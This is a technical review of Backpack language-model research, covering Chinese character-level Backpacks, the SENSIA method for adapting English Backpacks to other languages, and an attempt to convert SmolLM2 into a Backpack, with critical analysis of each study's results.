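When sense finetuning taught the English Backpack the capital of Nauru, it changed senses of "aur", a word piece that also occurs in other words. Shared word pieces are mainly a problem for rare words in English. In a Chinese model whose tokens are single characters, the problem affects most words, because most Chinese words have two or more characters. Hewitt and colleagues had named tokenization as a possible obstacle, since the sense vectors of small word pieces are hard to interpret even in English. Sun and Hewitt tested this with the first Backpacks in a language other than English, which they presented at a workshop in Singapore in December 2023.

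Most characters have a meaning, but it doesn't always help with the meaning of the word. 电脑 ("computer") joins "electric" and "brain", which hint at the meaning. In the loanword 沙发 (shāfā, "sofa"), the first character means "sand", but both characters were chosen only for their sound. The idiom 画蛇添足, literally "draw a snake and add feet", means spoiling something by overdoing it. A Backpack that reads characters has no sense vectors for any of these words. It has 16 for 电 and 16 for 脑, and it has to add these up to predict which words are likely to follow 电脑.

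Many Chinese models use tokenizers that merge frequent character combinations into single tokens. Sun and Hewitt used single-character tokens because they wanted to study characters. A practical Chinese Backpack could use merged tokens instead, which could make word meanings easier to represent.

### Accuracy at two sizes

Sun and Hewitt trained Backpacks with 27 and 134 million parameters and compared them with transformers of 18 and 104 million. Both Backpacks have 16 senses per character. The 14.3-gigabyte corpus consists of 4.1 million questions with answers, 2.5 million news articles and about a million Wikipedia entries. The larger models trained on about 123 billion characters. A Chinese character normally takes three bytes, so they must have gone through the corpus more than 20 times.

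Besides perplexity, Sun and Hewitt used a Chinese counterpart of LAMBADA with 4,827 passages of at least 150 characters. The task is to predict the last significant word, which has two to four characters. A few characters can follow that word, and a left-to-right model can't use them when predicting it. They therefore generated ten candidates and penalized those that made the real ending improbable.

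| Model | Parameters | Perplexity | Correct word ranked first | Correct word in top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller Backpack | 27M | 16.25 | 2.98% | 7.46% |
| Smaller transformer | 18M | 16.66 | 2.44% | 5.51% |
| Larger Backpack | 134M | 9.18 | 4.16% | 10.60% |
| Larger transformer | 104M | 8.87 | 4.27% | 10.42% |

These perplexities are per character, so they aren't comparable to the English ones. The smaller Backpack's perplexity is 2.5% lower than the transformer's, and the larger Backpack's is 3.5% higher. In English, the Backpack's lead also shrank with size, but the Backpack never quite fell behind.

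The results on the word test were similar. At the smaller size, the Backpack ranked the right word in its top three for about 94 more passages than the transformer did, which is too many to be chance. At the larger size, the transformer ranked the right word first in about five more passages than the Backpack did, which is effectively a tie. Sun and Hewitt's remark that Backpacks do significantly better on this test therefore applies only to the smaller model.

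*Nano Backpack Language Model on Chinese Characters*, Sun's earlier course report on the same project, showed the larger Backpack clearly ahead of a transformer, with a perplexity of 10.74 against 12.60. But that transformer was a public Chinese GPT-2 that Sun hadn't trained. The lead disappeared when Sun and Hewitt trained their own transformer on the same text.

The Backpacks also had a small handicap. To offset part of the sense network's size, Sun and Hewitt took one transformer block out of the weight network. This probably doesn't explain the result at the larger size, because one block out of 12 should matter less than one out of six, and the smaller Backpack did well without it. (Their appendix puts the parameters that remain on top of the transformer's at under 10 million for the larger model, but the totals they report differ by 30 million.)

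Adding senses may help more in Chinese than in English. Sun compared two small Backpacks halfway through training and found a perplexity of 17.46 with 16 senses and 15.10 with 64, which is 14% lower. In English, the same increase in senses lowered perplexity by 7% to 8%. The difference may be because each Chinese character contributes to the meanings of many different words, but the training setups differ too much for a firm conclusion.

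### Unstable training

Sun's first attempt at the smaller Backpack failed with a gradient explosion, in which the parameter updates grow out of control. A second run mistakenly included a normalisation step just before the logits, which broke the model's linearity. The final version had an extra normalisation step inside the sense network and a shortcut that adds the output of that network's first half to each of the 16 sense vectors. The shortcut depends only on the character, so the vectors remain non-contextual, but all 16 vectors of a character now share a component.

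Even then, the Backpacks were harder to train than the transformers, which Sun and Hewitt blame on low-quality batches of text and the lack of normalisation after the weighted sum. The course report notes that training became steadier when a fourth graphics card raised the batch from 184,320 to 245,760 characters. This fits the first explanation, since a larger batch should dilute bad text.

Still, this explanation came after the fact. Sun's accidental run with normalised sums could have tested it, but the course report doesn't mention whether that run was stable. Skianis and colleagues instead normalise each sense vector when the sense network creates it. This seems the better place to normalise, because it limits the size of the vectors and leaves the prediction linear, although they don't report whether it made training more stable.

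### Whether a word's characters keep their proportions

Individual sense vectors in Chinese play roles similar to those in English. Sense 10 of a character tends to raise the scores of characters that complete a word. For 天 ("sky" or "day"), these include 津, which forms 天津 (the city of Tianjin), and 涯, which forms 天涯 ("distant land"). Sense 12 of 天 raises the scores of characters for "early", "night" and "wake up". In Sun's earlier model, sense 8 played the word-completing role.

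This still leaves the question of how 电 and 脑 together come to mean "computer". Sun and Hewitt suggest that the weight network gives a word's characters the same relative weights wherever the word occurs. The resulting fixed mixture of vectors would work much like a sense vector for the whole word. They expect this especially for words whose meaning doesn't follow from their characters.

To test this, they calculated each character's share of the word's total weight, separately for each sense index. For every prediction the model makes after reading the word, one takes the weight on the character and divides it by the combined weight on all the word's characters. The share is the average of these fractions. Suppose that in one text a sense index puts weights of 0.12 on 沙 and 0.28 on 滩, the characters of 沙滩 ("beach"), and in another text 0.21 and 0.49. The weights differ, but the shares are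 30% and 70% both times, so the word contributes the same mixture in both texts:

0.3 × (sense of 沙) + 0.7 × (sense of 滩)

Sun and Hewitt measured how far the shares deviated from their average across seven short prompts, such as "About WORD," and "I think WORD". They used 120 compounds, 102 loanwords and 104 idioms.

| Type of word | Within 10% | Between 10% and 20% | More than 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
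| Idioms | 84.9% | 13.9% | 1.2% |
| Compounds | 69.5% | 26.6% | 4.1% |
| Loanwords | 60.6% | 29.6% | 9.8% |

The shares thus stayed within 20% in about 96% of cases for compounds, 90% for loanwords and 99% for idioms. Individual words vary a lot, and Sun and Hewitt don't know why. For 手机 ("telephone", literally "hand machine"), all 16 senses stayed within 10%, while for 孤独 ("lonely"), nine of the 16 were off by more than 20%.

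The proportions are fairly stable, but the pattern only partly fits the hypothesis. Idioms were the most stable, as expected, while loanwords were the least stable, even though their characters don't indicate their meaning. Sun's course report had found loanwords more stable than compounds, and the larger set of words reversed that order.

The idioms' proportions may also seem more stable partly because each character's share is smaller, averaging 25% in a four-character idiom and 50% in a two-character word. If the 10% and 20% are percentage points, which is unclear, smaller shares have less room to vary. Sun and Hewitt also give no figures for neighbouring characters that don't form a word. If those keep their proportions just as well in such short prompts, the stability has little to do with whether the characters form a word.

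The printed formula also has an error. It divides by the number of characters after the word, which is zero in the four prompts that end with the word. Adding one to the divisor fixes this, and the actual calculation must have included a similar correction.

### Word similarity

If characters combine into words by simple addition, the average of their sense vectors should reflect some of the word's meaning. Sun and Hewitt tested this against human ratings of word pairs, using one sense index per model. For the transformers, they averaged the characters' embeddings instead.

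| Vectors | Wordsim-240 | Wordsim-297 |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller Backpack, sense 14 | 0.335 | 0.226 |
| Smaller transformer | 0.164 | 0.271 |
| Larger Backpack, sense 9 | 0.384 | 0.426 |
| Larger transformer | 0.225 | 0.334 |
| Word2vec (CBOW), trained on whole words | 0.561 | 0.626 |

The Backpacks do better in three of the four comparisons and worse in the other. All the character models are far behind word2vec, which has the advantage of one vector for each whole word. In English, the best senses outperformed word2vec, so the weak point is probably building words from characters, not the sense vectors themselves.

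The figures may be Spearman correlations, which compare the ranks of the scores, or Pearson correlations, which compare the scores themselves. Sun and Hewitt call them Spearman in the text but Pearson in the caption. The course report used Pearson and has identical figures for word2vec, so the rows may not all use the same measure. The size of the gap to word2vec is therefore less certain, but the gap is too large for a change of measure to remove it.

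Sun had also tried combining the characters using the weights the model assigns when it reads the word by itself. This did worse than the plain average for every model and on both sets of ratings. With the larger Backpack of the time, the correlation on Wordsim-297 was 0.364, against 0.491 for the plain average. This counts somewhat against the idea that the weights build the word's meaning. However, the weights may be good for predicting the next character without being good for measuring similarity, and a single word is an unusual text.

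### Removing gender bias from a character

Reducing the gender bias of a Chinese profession word requires finding the character that carries the bias. 士兵 ("soldier"), for example, combines 士 ("man" or "warrior") with 兵 ("arms"). Sun and Hewitt removed sense 15 from one character in each of four words and measured the bias ratio between 他 ("he") and 她 ("she") over five prompts, much as in the English experiment with sense 10.

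| Word | Transformer | Backpack | Sense 15 halved | Sense 15 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soldier | 70.32 | 58.13 | 34.95 | 21.34 |
| Police | 20.93 | 23.62 | 14.90 | 9.47 |
| Actor | 6.58 | 4.92 | 4.50 | 4.13 |
| Teacher | 2.45 | 4.69 | 4.13 | 3.65 |

The edit reduced the bias for every word, but a lot remains. In a single sentence, a ratio of 21 would still give one pronoun more than 95% of the two pronouns' combined probability. Sun and Hewitt point out that the edit reduces bias more for the most biased words. Part of this difference comes from measuring bias as a ratio. The ratio falls by 63% for "soldier" and 22% for "teacher", but its logarithm falls by 25% and 16%.

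Before any edit, the Chinese Backpack is more biased than the transformer for two of the four words. The English Backpack started out less biased than its transformer, but that now seems specific to those models.

An edit to a character carries over to other words that contain it. In the earlier model, Sun removed a sense of 兵, which lowered the ratio for "soldier" from 27.31 to 16.40 and for 伞兵 ("paratrooper") from 8.76 to 6.78. This is useful when the words share a stereotype, but less so for a character like 教 ("teach"), which appears in both "teacher" and 宗教 ("religion"). Nobody seems to have measured such side effects.

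Removing sense 15 from both characters of a word reduced gender bias less than removing it from one, which surprised Sun and Hewitt. They suspect that a model this small spreads gender information over several senses. A more specific guess is possible because, in a Backpack, deleting a sense can increase a lean towards "he" only if that sense favoured "she". The second character's sense 15 therefore probably countered the stereotype in at least some of the words.

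The account of the experiment has some discrepancies. Sun and Hewitt first write that sense 3 contributed most to the bias and that they reduced it, then report results for sense 15, and later mention that reducing sense 3 helped only with "police". In the course report, Sun removed sense 3 throughout. Most likely the gender sense had a different index in the retrained model, and they didn't update every number. The table also gives the edited character for "teacher" as 会, which isn't in the word. It should presumably be 教, as in the course report, since editing 会 couldn't have changed any of the five prompts.

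### Bringing out one part of a word

Because each character has its own vectors, it is also possible to change how much one character contributes to a word, which can't be done when the word is a single token. Sun and Hewitt multiplied the contribution of one character of 沙滩 ("beach") by four, then rescaled both so that the word's total contribution stayed the same. If both characters had contributed equally before, the favoured one would now count 1.6 times as much and the other 0.4 times as much. The table shows how the probabilities of some following characters changed, with 1 meaning no change.

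| Next character | 沙 ("sand") amplified | 滩 ("shore") amplified |
|---|---|---|
| 撒 (scatter) | 2.13 | 0.54 |
| 粒 (grain) | 1.74 | 0.55 |
| 堡 (castle) | 1.42 | 0.70 |
| 人 (people) | 0.78 | 1.23 |
| 海 (sea) | 0.62 | 1.24 |
| 晒 (bask) | 0.61 | 1.48 |

The unedited model generated text about many people being on the beach. Amplifying "sand" produced text about sand piles of all sizes, and amplifying "shore" produced text about people fishing by the sea. Sun and Hewitt imagine using this kind of editing in poetry and songwriting.

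This test covers only one word and a handful of hand-picked characters, but Sun ran it on the earlier model too, and all nine characters tested moved in the same directions. Some of the effect may be repetition, because the amplified text about sand piles uses 沙 again. In a second example, amplifying the first character of 理想 ("ideal") led the model to write 理解 ("understand"), which starts with the same character. But copying can't explain the rise of "grain" and "castle".

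### Idioms and words borrowed for their sound

Words for beaches suit this kind of edit because each character contributes an obvious part of the meaning. Idioms are harder to analyze this way. Given the first three characters of 画蛇添足, the model correctly predicted 足 ("foot"), but Sun and Hewitt couldn't find a sense responsible for the prediction. No single sense index led to the right character with either 16 or 64 senses, and none of the 16 vectors they inspected had an unusually high or low score for it.

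The prediction must therefore come from many small contributions. Three characters with 16 senses each make 48 terms. If each term raised the score of 足 by only 0.1 relative to a rival, the total difference would be 4.8, or odds of about 120 to 1. One can still calculate every term exactly, but a list of the top-scoring characters for any one sense would not reveal the idiom.

Loanwords cause more trouble for editing. Someone who wants to change what the model associates with "sofa" can edit only the vectors of 沙 and 发. The model uses the same vectors of 沙 for beaches, deserts, 沙俄 ("Tsarist Russia") and the football club Schalke 04, whose Chinese name begins with the character. In Sun's earlier model, one sense of 沙 had "04" as its top-scoring token. The vectors evidently encode some of these borrowed uses, but no vector of 沙 is used only for "sofa".

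Sun and Hewitt have no solution for such words and expect similar trouble in other languages with many transliterations, such as Korean. They hope that more senses, larger models and more data would make complex words easier to interpret. More senses might give 沙 a vector mainly for its use as a sound, but "sofa" and "Schalke" would still share that vector. A tokenizer that treats frequent words as single tokens would solve the problem for those words, but it would require a larger vocabulary and prevent edits like the one to "beach". Using an English tokenizer on Chinese can make the problem worse, as Cruz and colleagues found.

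## Adapting an English Backpack to other languages

Sun and Hewitt trained their Chinese Backpacks from scratch, which takes a lot of text. In January 2026, Cruz and colleagues published SENSIA (Sense-based Symmetric Interlingual Alignment), a method that adapts a trained English Backpack to another language using translated sentences. Their idea is that the English sense vectors already capture meanings, so the model mostly has to learn how the other language expresses them. They adapted separate copies of the English model to Estonian, Indonesian, Swahili and Turkish. These languages come from four families, but all use the Latin alphabet.

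### Translated pairs and three losses

For each language, Cruz and colleagues collected two million sentence pairs from OPUS, a public collection of translations that includes film subtitles, Wikipedia articles and talks. They kept pairs whose two sentences were similar in length and, according to an existing multilingual model called LaBSE, close in meaning.

Training minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

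total = w₁ × sense loss + w₂ × context loss + w₃ × language-modelling loss

The sense loss compares sentences by their sense vectors. It mixes the 16 sense vectors of each token into one, averages the results over the sentence and rescales the average to length 1. The context loss instead uses the model's final state at the last token of the sentence. The language-modelling loss is the usual next-token prediction loss, applied only to the new language. It includes label smoothing, which spreads 5% of the target probability evenly over the vocabulary to discourage overconfidence.

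The sense and context losses are contrastive: they train the model to tell a sentence's real translation from wrong ones. Suppose a batch has two sentence pairs, and the cosines between their vectors are as follows (invented numbers):

| | Perawat itu lelah | Supnya panas |
|---|---|---|
| The nurse is tired | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| The soup is hot | 0.6 | 0.7 |

The loss divides each cosine by a temperature, which is 0.05 for the sense loss, and applies softmax to every row and every column. In the first row, 0.5 and 0.4 become 10 and 8, so the right translation gets a probability of 0.88. The second row also gives 0.88. The columns test the match from Indonesian to English. "Perawat itu lelah" is closer to the soup sentence than to its own translation, so the right answer gets only 0.12. For "Supnya panas" it gets 0.998. The loss is the average negative logarithm of these four probabilities:

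(0.13 + 0.13 + 2.13 + 0.00) / 4 = 0.60

Most of this comes from the one wrong match, so training mainly moves "Perawat itu lelah" towards the nurse sentence and away from the soup sentence. If training didn't also move sentences away from wrong translations, the model could make all translations match perfectly by giving every sentence the same vector. The real batches contain 64 pairs, so each sentence has up to 63 wrong translations.

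The weights of the three losses change gradually over 150,000 training steps:

| Phase | Steps | Sense loss | Context loss | Language-modelling loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 30,000 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.02 |
| Joint | 45,000 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Polish | 75,000 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 |

The model learns to match sentences first and to write fluently later. Cruz and colleagues originally gave the polish phase 30% of the steps, but lengthened it because the language-modelling loss was still falling.

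For most of the languages, the adapted model ranks the right translation first about 97% of the time on FLORES, a standard set of translated sentences. This shows that the alignment worked, but the model is trained directly for this task, so the score is weak evidence of how well it has learned the language.

### Whether the adapted model is still a Backpack

A Backpack's guarantee of direction holds only if the logits are a linear function of non-contextual vectors. Cruz and colleagues describe this part of their model inconsistently. In the main text, the mixture of sense vectors goes straight to the output layer, as in any Backpack, but in an appendix it first goes through "the frozen transformer", which would break the guarantee.

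The public code for the original English Backpack agrees with the main text. In the file *backpack model*, the final state is the weighted sum of the sense vectors, with no transformer after it. If SENSIA uses this code, the adapted model is still log-linear, and the appendix is probably loosely worded. In their later work, Cruz and Aji also describe a Backpack's final state as a mixture of sense vectors. However, no training code for SENSIA seems to be public. Anyone with an adapted model could settle the question by summing the contributions of all its senses and comparing the total with its logits, as Skianis and colleagues did for the English model.

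The polish phase is also hard to reconcile with the original design. Cruz and colleagues freeze the sense vectors and the network that weights them, while the transformer and the output layer keep learning. But most of the computation of the weights happens in the transformer, so the weights can still change. The code in *modeling backpack gpt2* also gives the sense network and the transformer the same embedding table, which a Backpack uses as its output layer as well. If the adapted model shares this table, training the output layer changes the input to the sense network, and therefore the sense vectors. They would still be non-contextual, so the guarantee would hold, but they wouldn't be frozen.

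The formula for the sense loss has a similar problem. It weights a token's senses by the lengths of their vectors, which Cruz and colleagues treat as a measure of relevance in context. But the vectors, and therefore their lengths, depend only on the token. Taken literally, the formula gives a sentence the same vector whatever order its words come in, as in word2vec. Only the context loss would then depend on word order.

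Even if the guarantee holds, it is less useful for editing than in English. The adapted models keep GPT-2's English tokenizer, which splits the four languages into tokens of about three letters on average, so many words have no sense vectors of their own. Words with the same spelling also share their vectors across languages. "Air" means "water" in Indonesian, so an edit to its senses would affect both the English and the Indonesian word. Cruz and colleagues don't try any edits on the adapted models.

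### Accuracy in four languages

Cruz and colleagues tested the models on three sets of multiple-choice questions. In XCOPA, the model picks the more plausible of two possible causes or effects of an event. In XStoryCloze, it picks one of two endings for a short story. In Belebele, it answers questions about a passage, each with four options. Random guessing would score about 50% on XCOPA and XStoryCloze and 25% on Belebele.

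The experiments compared SENSIA with three alternatives. The first is an English GPT-2 finetuned on the same text in the new language. The second, dense alignment, applies a contrastive loss to a transformer's ordinary internal vectors, without senses. The third is Goldfish, a family of single-language GPT-2 models, each trained from scratch on a gigabyte of text.

| Test | Language | Finetuned GPT-2 | Dense alignment | SENSIA | From scratch |
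|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCOPA | Estonian | 47.6% | 47.6% | 51.2% | 52.0% |
| XCOPA | Indonesian | 48.4% | 51.2% | 51.6% | 58.4% |
| XCOPA | Swahili | 52.8% | 51.2% | 55.2% | 55.0% |
| XCOPA | Turkish | 51.0% | 51.4% | 55.4% | 56.2% |
| XStoryCloze | Indonesian | 50.8% | 51.6% | 52.9% | 53.2% |
| XStoryCloze | Swahili | 51.6% | 54.1% | 54.2% | 53.2% |
| Belebele | Estonian | 25.2% | 26.7% | 29.1% | 29.3% |
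| Belebele | Indonesian | 23.4% | 27.9% | 29.1% | 28.0% |
| Belebele | Swahili | 24.9% | 26.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
| Belebele | Turkish | 26.6% | 25.9% | 30.7% | 30.9% |

SENSIA scores higher than finetuning and dense alignment in all ten rows, by an average of 3.6 and 2.3 points respectively. It is about half a point behind the models trained from scratch, mainly because of one bad result on Indonesian XCOPA.

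All of these scores are close to chance. Cruz and Aji later used the same tests and estimated 95% margins of error of about 4.4 points for XCOPA, 2.5 for XStoryCloze and 3 for Belebele. By that standard, the finetuned GPT-2 is no better than guessing in any row. SENSIA is above chance in eight rows, but not on XCOPA in Estonian or Indonesian. Even the much larger XGLM, a multilingual model with 7.5 billion parameters, gets only 56% to 58% on XCOPA in these languages.

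Cruz and colleagues emphasise that SENSIA needs much less text in the new language than training from scratch, between 246 and 509 megabytes instead of a gigabyte. These figures, however, exclude the English training data and the English half of each sentence pair. For many languages, translated sentences are also harder to find than ordinary text.

### How the answers were scored

The comparison with the other adapted models also favours SENSIA through its scoring formula:

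score = (1 − λ) × PMI + λ × log p(answer given question) + α × length of answer

PMI, or pointwise mutual information, measures how much the question raises the probability of the answer. It corrects for answers that are likely after any question. Cruz and colleagues tried values of λ and α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and chose the best for SENSIA in each language and test. They then used the same settings for finetuned GPT-2 and dense alignment to keep the comparison consistent, but this meant only SENSIA had settings chosen to suit it. The Goldfish scores for these four languages come from earlier work.

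It is also unclear which questions they used for the search. They mention only the XCOPA validation questions, but they must have used others too, because the best settings differ between tests in the same language. If those others included test questions, SENSIA's scores are somewhat too high. For the Indonesian stories, the search picked an α of 1, the largest value available. With that value, the formula as written would mostly choose the longer ending, so the description may leave out a step that rescales the length.

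Scoring settings can affect results more than the choice of method. In a separate experiment on model size, Cruz and colleagues used fixed scoring settings, and the smallest SENSIA model scored 2.8 points lower on average in Indonesian and Swahili than in the table above. The Indonesian model seems to be the same in both experiments, since its perplexity is 10.58 in each. The 2.8-point drop is larger than SENSIA's average lead over dense alignment, so that lead might disappear if each method had its own best settings.

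### Which parts of the method matter

Perplexity doesn't depend on the scoring formula, and it provides better evidence that the alignment helps. Cruz and colleagues retrained the Indonesian model six times, leaving out one loss or phase each time:

| Left out | XCOPA | XStoryCloze | Belebele | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.6% | 52.9% | 29.1% | 10.58 |
| Sense loss | 48.4% | 52.4% | 25.2% | 13.64 |
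| Context loss | 49.8% | 52.3% | 27.8% | 13.83 |
| Language-modelling loss | 50.0% | 48.4% | 23.2% | 77 million |
| Alignment phase | 51.2% | 45.3% | 25.8% | 13.66 |
| Joint phase | 49.8% | 45.6% | 27.8% | 14.57 |
| Polish phase | 51.0% | 46.5% | 26.9% | 14.55 |

Leaving out either contrastive loss raises perplexity by about 30%. Matching Indonesian sentences with English ones therefore seems to help the model predict Indonesian, although each result comes from only one run. Cruz and colleagues describe the effect on fluency as small, which understates the benefit of their method.

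The accuracies are harder to interpret. Random guessing would get about half of the stories right, but without one of the phases the model scores 45% to 47%, which is further below 50% than chance easily explains. The scoring formula probably biased these models towards the wrong endings, perhaps through the length term.

The test that keeps only each token's top sense, mentioned earlier for Swahili, gave similar results in the other three languages. Cruz and colleagues also tried giving all 16 senses equal weights:

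| Language | Loss with all senses | Loss with only the top sense | Loss with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonian | 3.28 | 8.95 | 10.16 |
| Indonesian | 2.88 | 8.58 | 10.10 |
| Swahili | 2.98 | 8.77 | 10.10 |
| Turkish | 2.82 | 8.83 | 10.13 |

Keeping only the top sense adds about 6 nats, the unit of loss when one uses natural logarithms. This multiplies perplexity by between 290 and 410. Equal weights are even worse, and come close to the loss of 10.8 that a model would get by giving every token the same probability. The models clearly need both several senses and the right weights, though they had never trained under either restriction. (A loss of 2.88 implies a perplexity of 17.8 for Indonesian, well above the 10.58 reported elsewhere. The losses may include the label-smoothing penalty.)

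### Comparing senses across languages

Cruz and colleagues also tested whether adaptation keeps the structure of the English senses. They used two methods to compare the sense vectors of English words from FLORES with those of their translations. As a control, they used an English Backpack trained on the new language with only the language-modelling loss.

The first comparison tests whether the senses of "nurse" relate to each other in the same way as the senses of "perawat". Each word's 16 senses form 120 pairs, and each pair has a cosine. If senses 3 and 12 of "nurse" are similar but senses 3 and 7 are not, the same may be true of "perawat". The Spearman correlation between the two lists of 120 cosines measures how well these patterns match. It can be high even if no sense of "nurse" resembles a sense of "perawat".

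For the second comparison, Cruz and colleagues combined the senses of each word into one vector and collected 10,000 pairs of these vectors. They then used Procrustes analysis to find the single rotation that brings the new language's vectors as close as possible to their English counterparts, and averaged the cosines between the paired vectors after the rotation.

| Language | Correlation, SENSIA | Correlation, control | Cosine, SENSIA | Cosine, control |
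|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonian | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Indonesian | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Swahili | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| Turkish | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.26 |

Cruz and colleagues see the moderate correlations as a good sign. In their view, very high values would mean that the model had memorised the English arrangement, and very low values would mean that meanings had drifted. But they don't specify where either range begins, so almost any intermediate value would fit this reading.

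The differences from the control are better evidence. They are around 0.1 in every language and on both measures, so SENSIA makes a word's senses more like those of its translation. However, about two thirds of each correlation is present without any alignment, and this part may have little to do with translation. One network produces the senses of all tokens, so even unrelated words could have somewhat similar arrangements. Comparing "nurse" with randomly chosen Indonesian words would show how similar the arrangements of unrelated words are.

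The cosines are also hard to interpret on their own, because Cruz and colleagues measured them on the same word pairs they had used to find the rotation. A rotation in 768 dimensions has nearly 295,000 adjustable parameters, enough to find some agreement between unrelated vectors. For vectors pointing in random directions, the expected average cosine after the best rotation is about

8/(3π) × √(768 / 10,000) = 0.24

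Real vectors aren't spread evenly in all directions, which should lower this figure, while repeated words among the 10,000 pairs should raise it. Much of the control's 0.26 to 0.33 could therefore come from fitting the rotation. Fitting it on half of the words and measuring the cosines on the other half would remove this effect.

Neither comparison directly tests whether the English senses survive. Cruz and colleagues could have tested this by comparing the vectors of "nurse" before and after adaptation, or by measuring the adapted model's perplexity on English text, but they report neither. They also suggest that Indonesian aligns better than Turkish because its word forms are simpler, but the control shows the same gap between the two languages, so the contrastive losses don't seem to cause the gap.

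### Larger models and less data

To test the effect of size, Cruz and colleagues trained English Backpacks with larger weight networks and adapted each to Indonesian and Swahili. The table shows the results with the fixed scoring settings. The sizes in the column headings include the weight network but not the sense network.

| Measure | Language | 124M | 345M | 762M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCOPA | Indonesian | 47.4% | 48.4% | 51.4% |
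| XCOPA | Swahili | 53.6% | 54.4% | 54.8% |
| XStoryCloze | Indonesian | 50.8% | 51.6% | 51.9% |
| XStoryCloze | Swahili | 51.1% | 52.8% | 53.0% |
| Belebele | Indonesian | 26.1% | 26.9% | 27.3% |
| Belebele | Swahili | 25.7% | 27.8% | 29.1% |
| Perplexity | Indonesian | 10.58 | 9.90 | 8.18 |
| Perplexity | Swahili | 11.76 | 11.68 | 11.52 |

Every increase in size improves every result, which would be unlikely if size made no difference. But accuracy rises by an average of only about 2.2 points from the smallest model to the largest, and the largest Indonesian model still isn't clearly better than guessing on any of the three tests. Perplexity falls by 23% in Indonesian but only 2% in Swahili. Cruz and colleagues suspect that the training data limits progress on stories and reading comprehension, because the translated sentences are mostly short and come without context, and they suggest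 using longer translated documents.

Cruz and colleagues also tried using only 100,000 sentence pairs, a twentieth of the original number. Average accuracy fell by 2.5 points in Indonesian and 3.3 in Swahili, which they describe as a graceful decline. But the scores were 49% on XCOPA, 51% on XStoryCloze and 26% to 27% on Belebele, so none is clearly above chance and there was little room to fall further. With 150,000 steps, training would also have gone through the smaller dataset 96 times. They don't report perplexity, which would show how much of the language the model had still learned. SENSIA may well be useful for languages with few translations, but this experiment is weak evidence for it.

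### Chinese with an English tokenizer

All four languages use letters that GPT-2's tokenizer handles reasonably well. Cruz and colleagues chose Chinese as a hard case and kept the English tokenizer, which breaks Chinese text into long sequences of fragments.

| Test | SENSIA | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| XCOPA | 48.0% | 54.2% |
| XStoryCloze | 50.7% | 49.4% |
| Belebele | 26.1% | 31.4% |

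The adapted model performs at chance on all three tests. Its slight lead on XStoryCloze isn't evidence of an advantage, since the other model is at chance there too. The adapted model probably fails because the fragments often have no meaning of their own, whereas Sun and Hewitt's models had sense vectors for whole characters. The experiment doesn't isolate the tokenizer's effect, though, because Chinese differs from the other four languages in more than its script. Cruz and colleagues want to try replacing or extending the tokenizer while keeping the learned senses.

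### Backpacks trained on several languages

Nobody appears to have trained a Backpack on several languages from the start. In a November 2026 review of the follow-up work, Skianis and colleagues listed only the Chinese models and SENSIA as projects beyond English. Cruz and Aji applied SENSIA to a transformer with added sense vectors in May 2026, but they too started with English and adapted the model to one language at a time.

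Training a Backpack on mixed-language text would show whether English "nurse" and Indonesian "perawat" develop similar senses without translated sentences linking them. A tokenizer built for several languages would also give more words their own sense vectors, which would make those words easier to edit. The main drawback would be storage. With a vocabulary of 250,000 tokens and 16 senses per token, a lookup table would hold about 3.1 billion numbers, five times as many as the English model's.

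## Converting an existing transformer, or adding senses beside it

Every successful Backpack described so far was trained as a Backpack from the start. This limits the design's use, because nearly all strong language models are ordinary transformers, and training a Backpack of the same quality would be expensive. In their 2024 work on model editing, Hewitt and colleagues call the Backpack a "drop-in replacement" for the transformer. It takes the same input and gives the same kind of output, but a trained transformer's parameters won't necessarily work in a Backpack. In May 2026, Cruz and Aji tried to convert a trained transformer into a Backpack.

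### The conversion experiments

The conversion started from SmolLM2-360M, an English-only transformer with 362 million parameters and final states of 960 numbers. SmolLM2 became the weight network of a Backpack, so every prediction had to come from a weighted sum of sense vectors. The resulting model was then trained in several ways. Continued training used the ordinary next-token loss. Distillation also trained the Backpack to match the original SmolLM2's next-token probabilities. Two further runs used distillation but froze the original network and its output matrix, so only the new parts were trained.

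The table shows perplexity on English sentences from FLORES and accuracy on LAMA, in which the model fills in the missing word of a factual statement.

| Model | Perplexity | Fact ranked first | Fact in top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SmolLM2-360M | 25.1 | 31.6% | 52.5% |
| Continued training | 356.9 | 7.0% | 14.6% |
| Distillation | 196.3 | 4.2% | 13.5% |
| Distillation, original frozen, 8 senses | 826.0 | 5.2% | 14.0% |
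| Distillation, original frozen, 32 senses | 236.9 | 12.5% | 26.6% |

Even the best conversion had almost eight times the perplexity of the original model. Each token's sense vectors still differed from one another, with an average cosine slightly below zero in the three conversions where Cruz and Aji report it.

Cruz and Aji conclude from the frozen runs that the Backpack's form of output caused the conversion to fail. If the only cause had been training damage to the original parameters, freezing those parameters should have prevented the failure. Freezing preserved some facts, but perplexity stayed very high.

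However, freezing also prevents the transformer from learning its new job. In a Backpack trained from scratch, every block learns to compute useful sense weights. The frozen SmolLM2 produces states suited to predicting tokens, and one small new layer has to turn them into weights. The number of senses also mattered a great deal. Going from 8 to 32 cut perplexity by a factor of 3.5, and Cruz and Aji report no conversion with more than 32. (The extra senses also made the sense network several times larger, so some of the improvement may come from that.)

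### How many directions the final states use

Cruz and Aji offer a geometric explanation for the failure. They collected 10,000 final states from the original SmolLM2 as it processed FineWeb, a web text dataset that was part of its training data. They subtracted the average state and looked for the directions along which the states vary most. If the states all lay on a plane, for example, two directions would account for all the variance.

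| Directions kept | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| 8 | 71.2% |
| 32 | 84.9% |
| 64 | 88.3% |
| 287 | 95% |
| 697 | 99% |

They write the final state of a converted model at one position as

h = α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + α_K v_K

where the weights are non-negative and sum to one. With 32 senses, h is a mixture of at most 32 vectors, whereas the original states spread over hundreds of directions. The converted model, they argue, can't represent everything the original uses.

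The argument is suggestive but, as Cruz and Aji acknowledge, not a proof. The vectors v₁ to v_K change from position to position, so mixtures from different texts can span far more than K dimensions. Even a model with one vector per token, like word2vec, can have vectors that together span all 960 dimensions.

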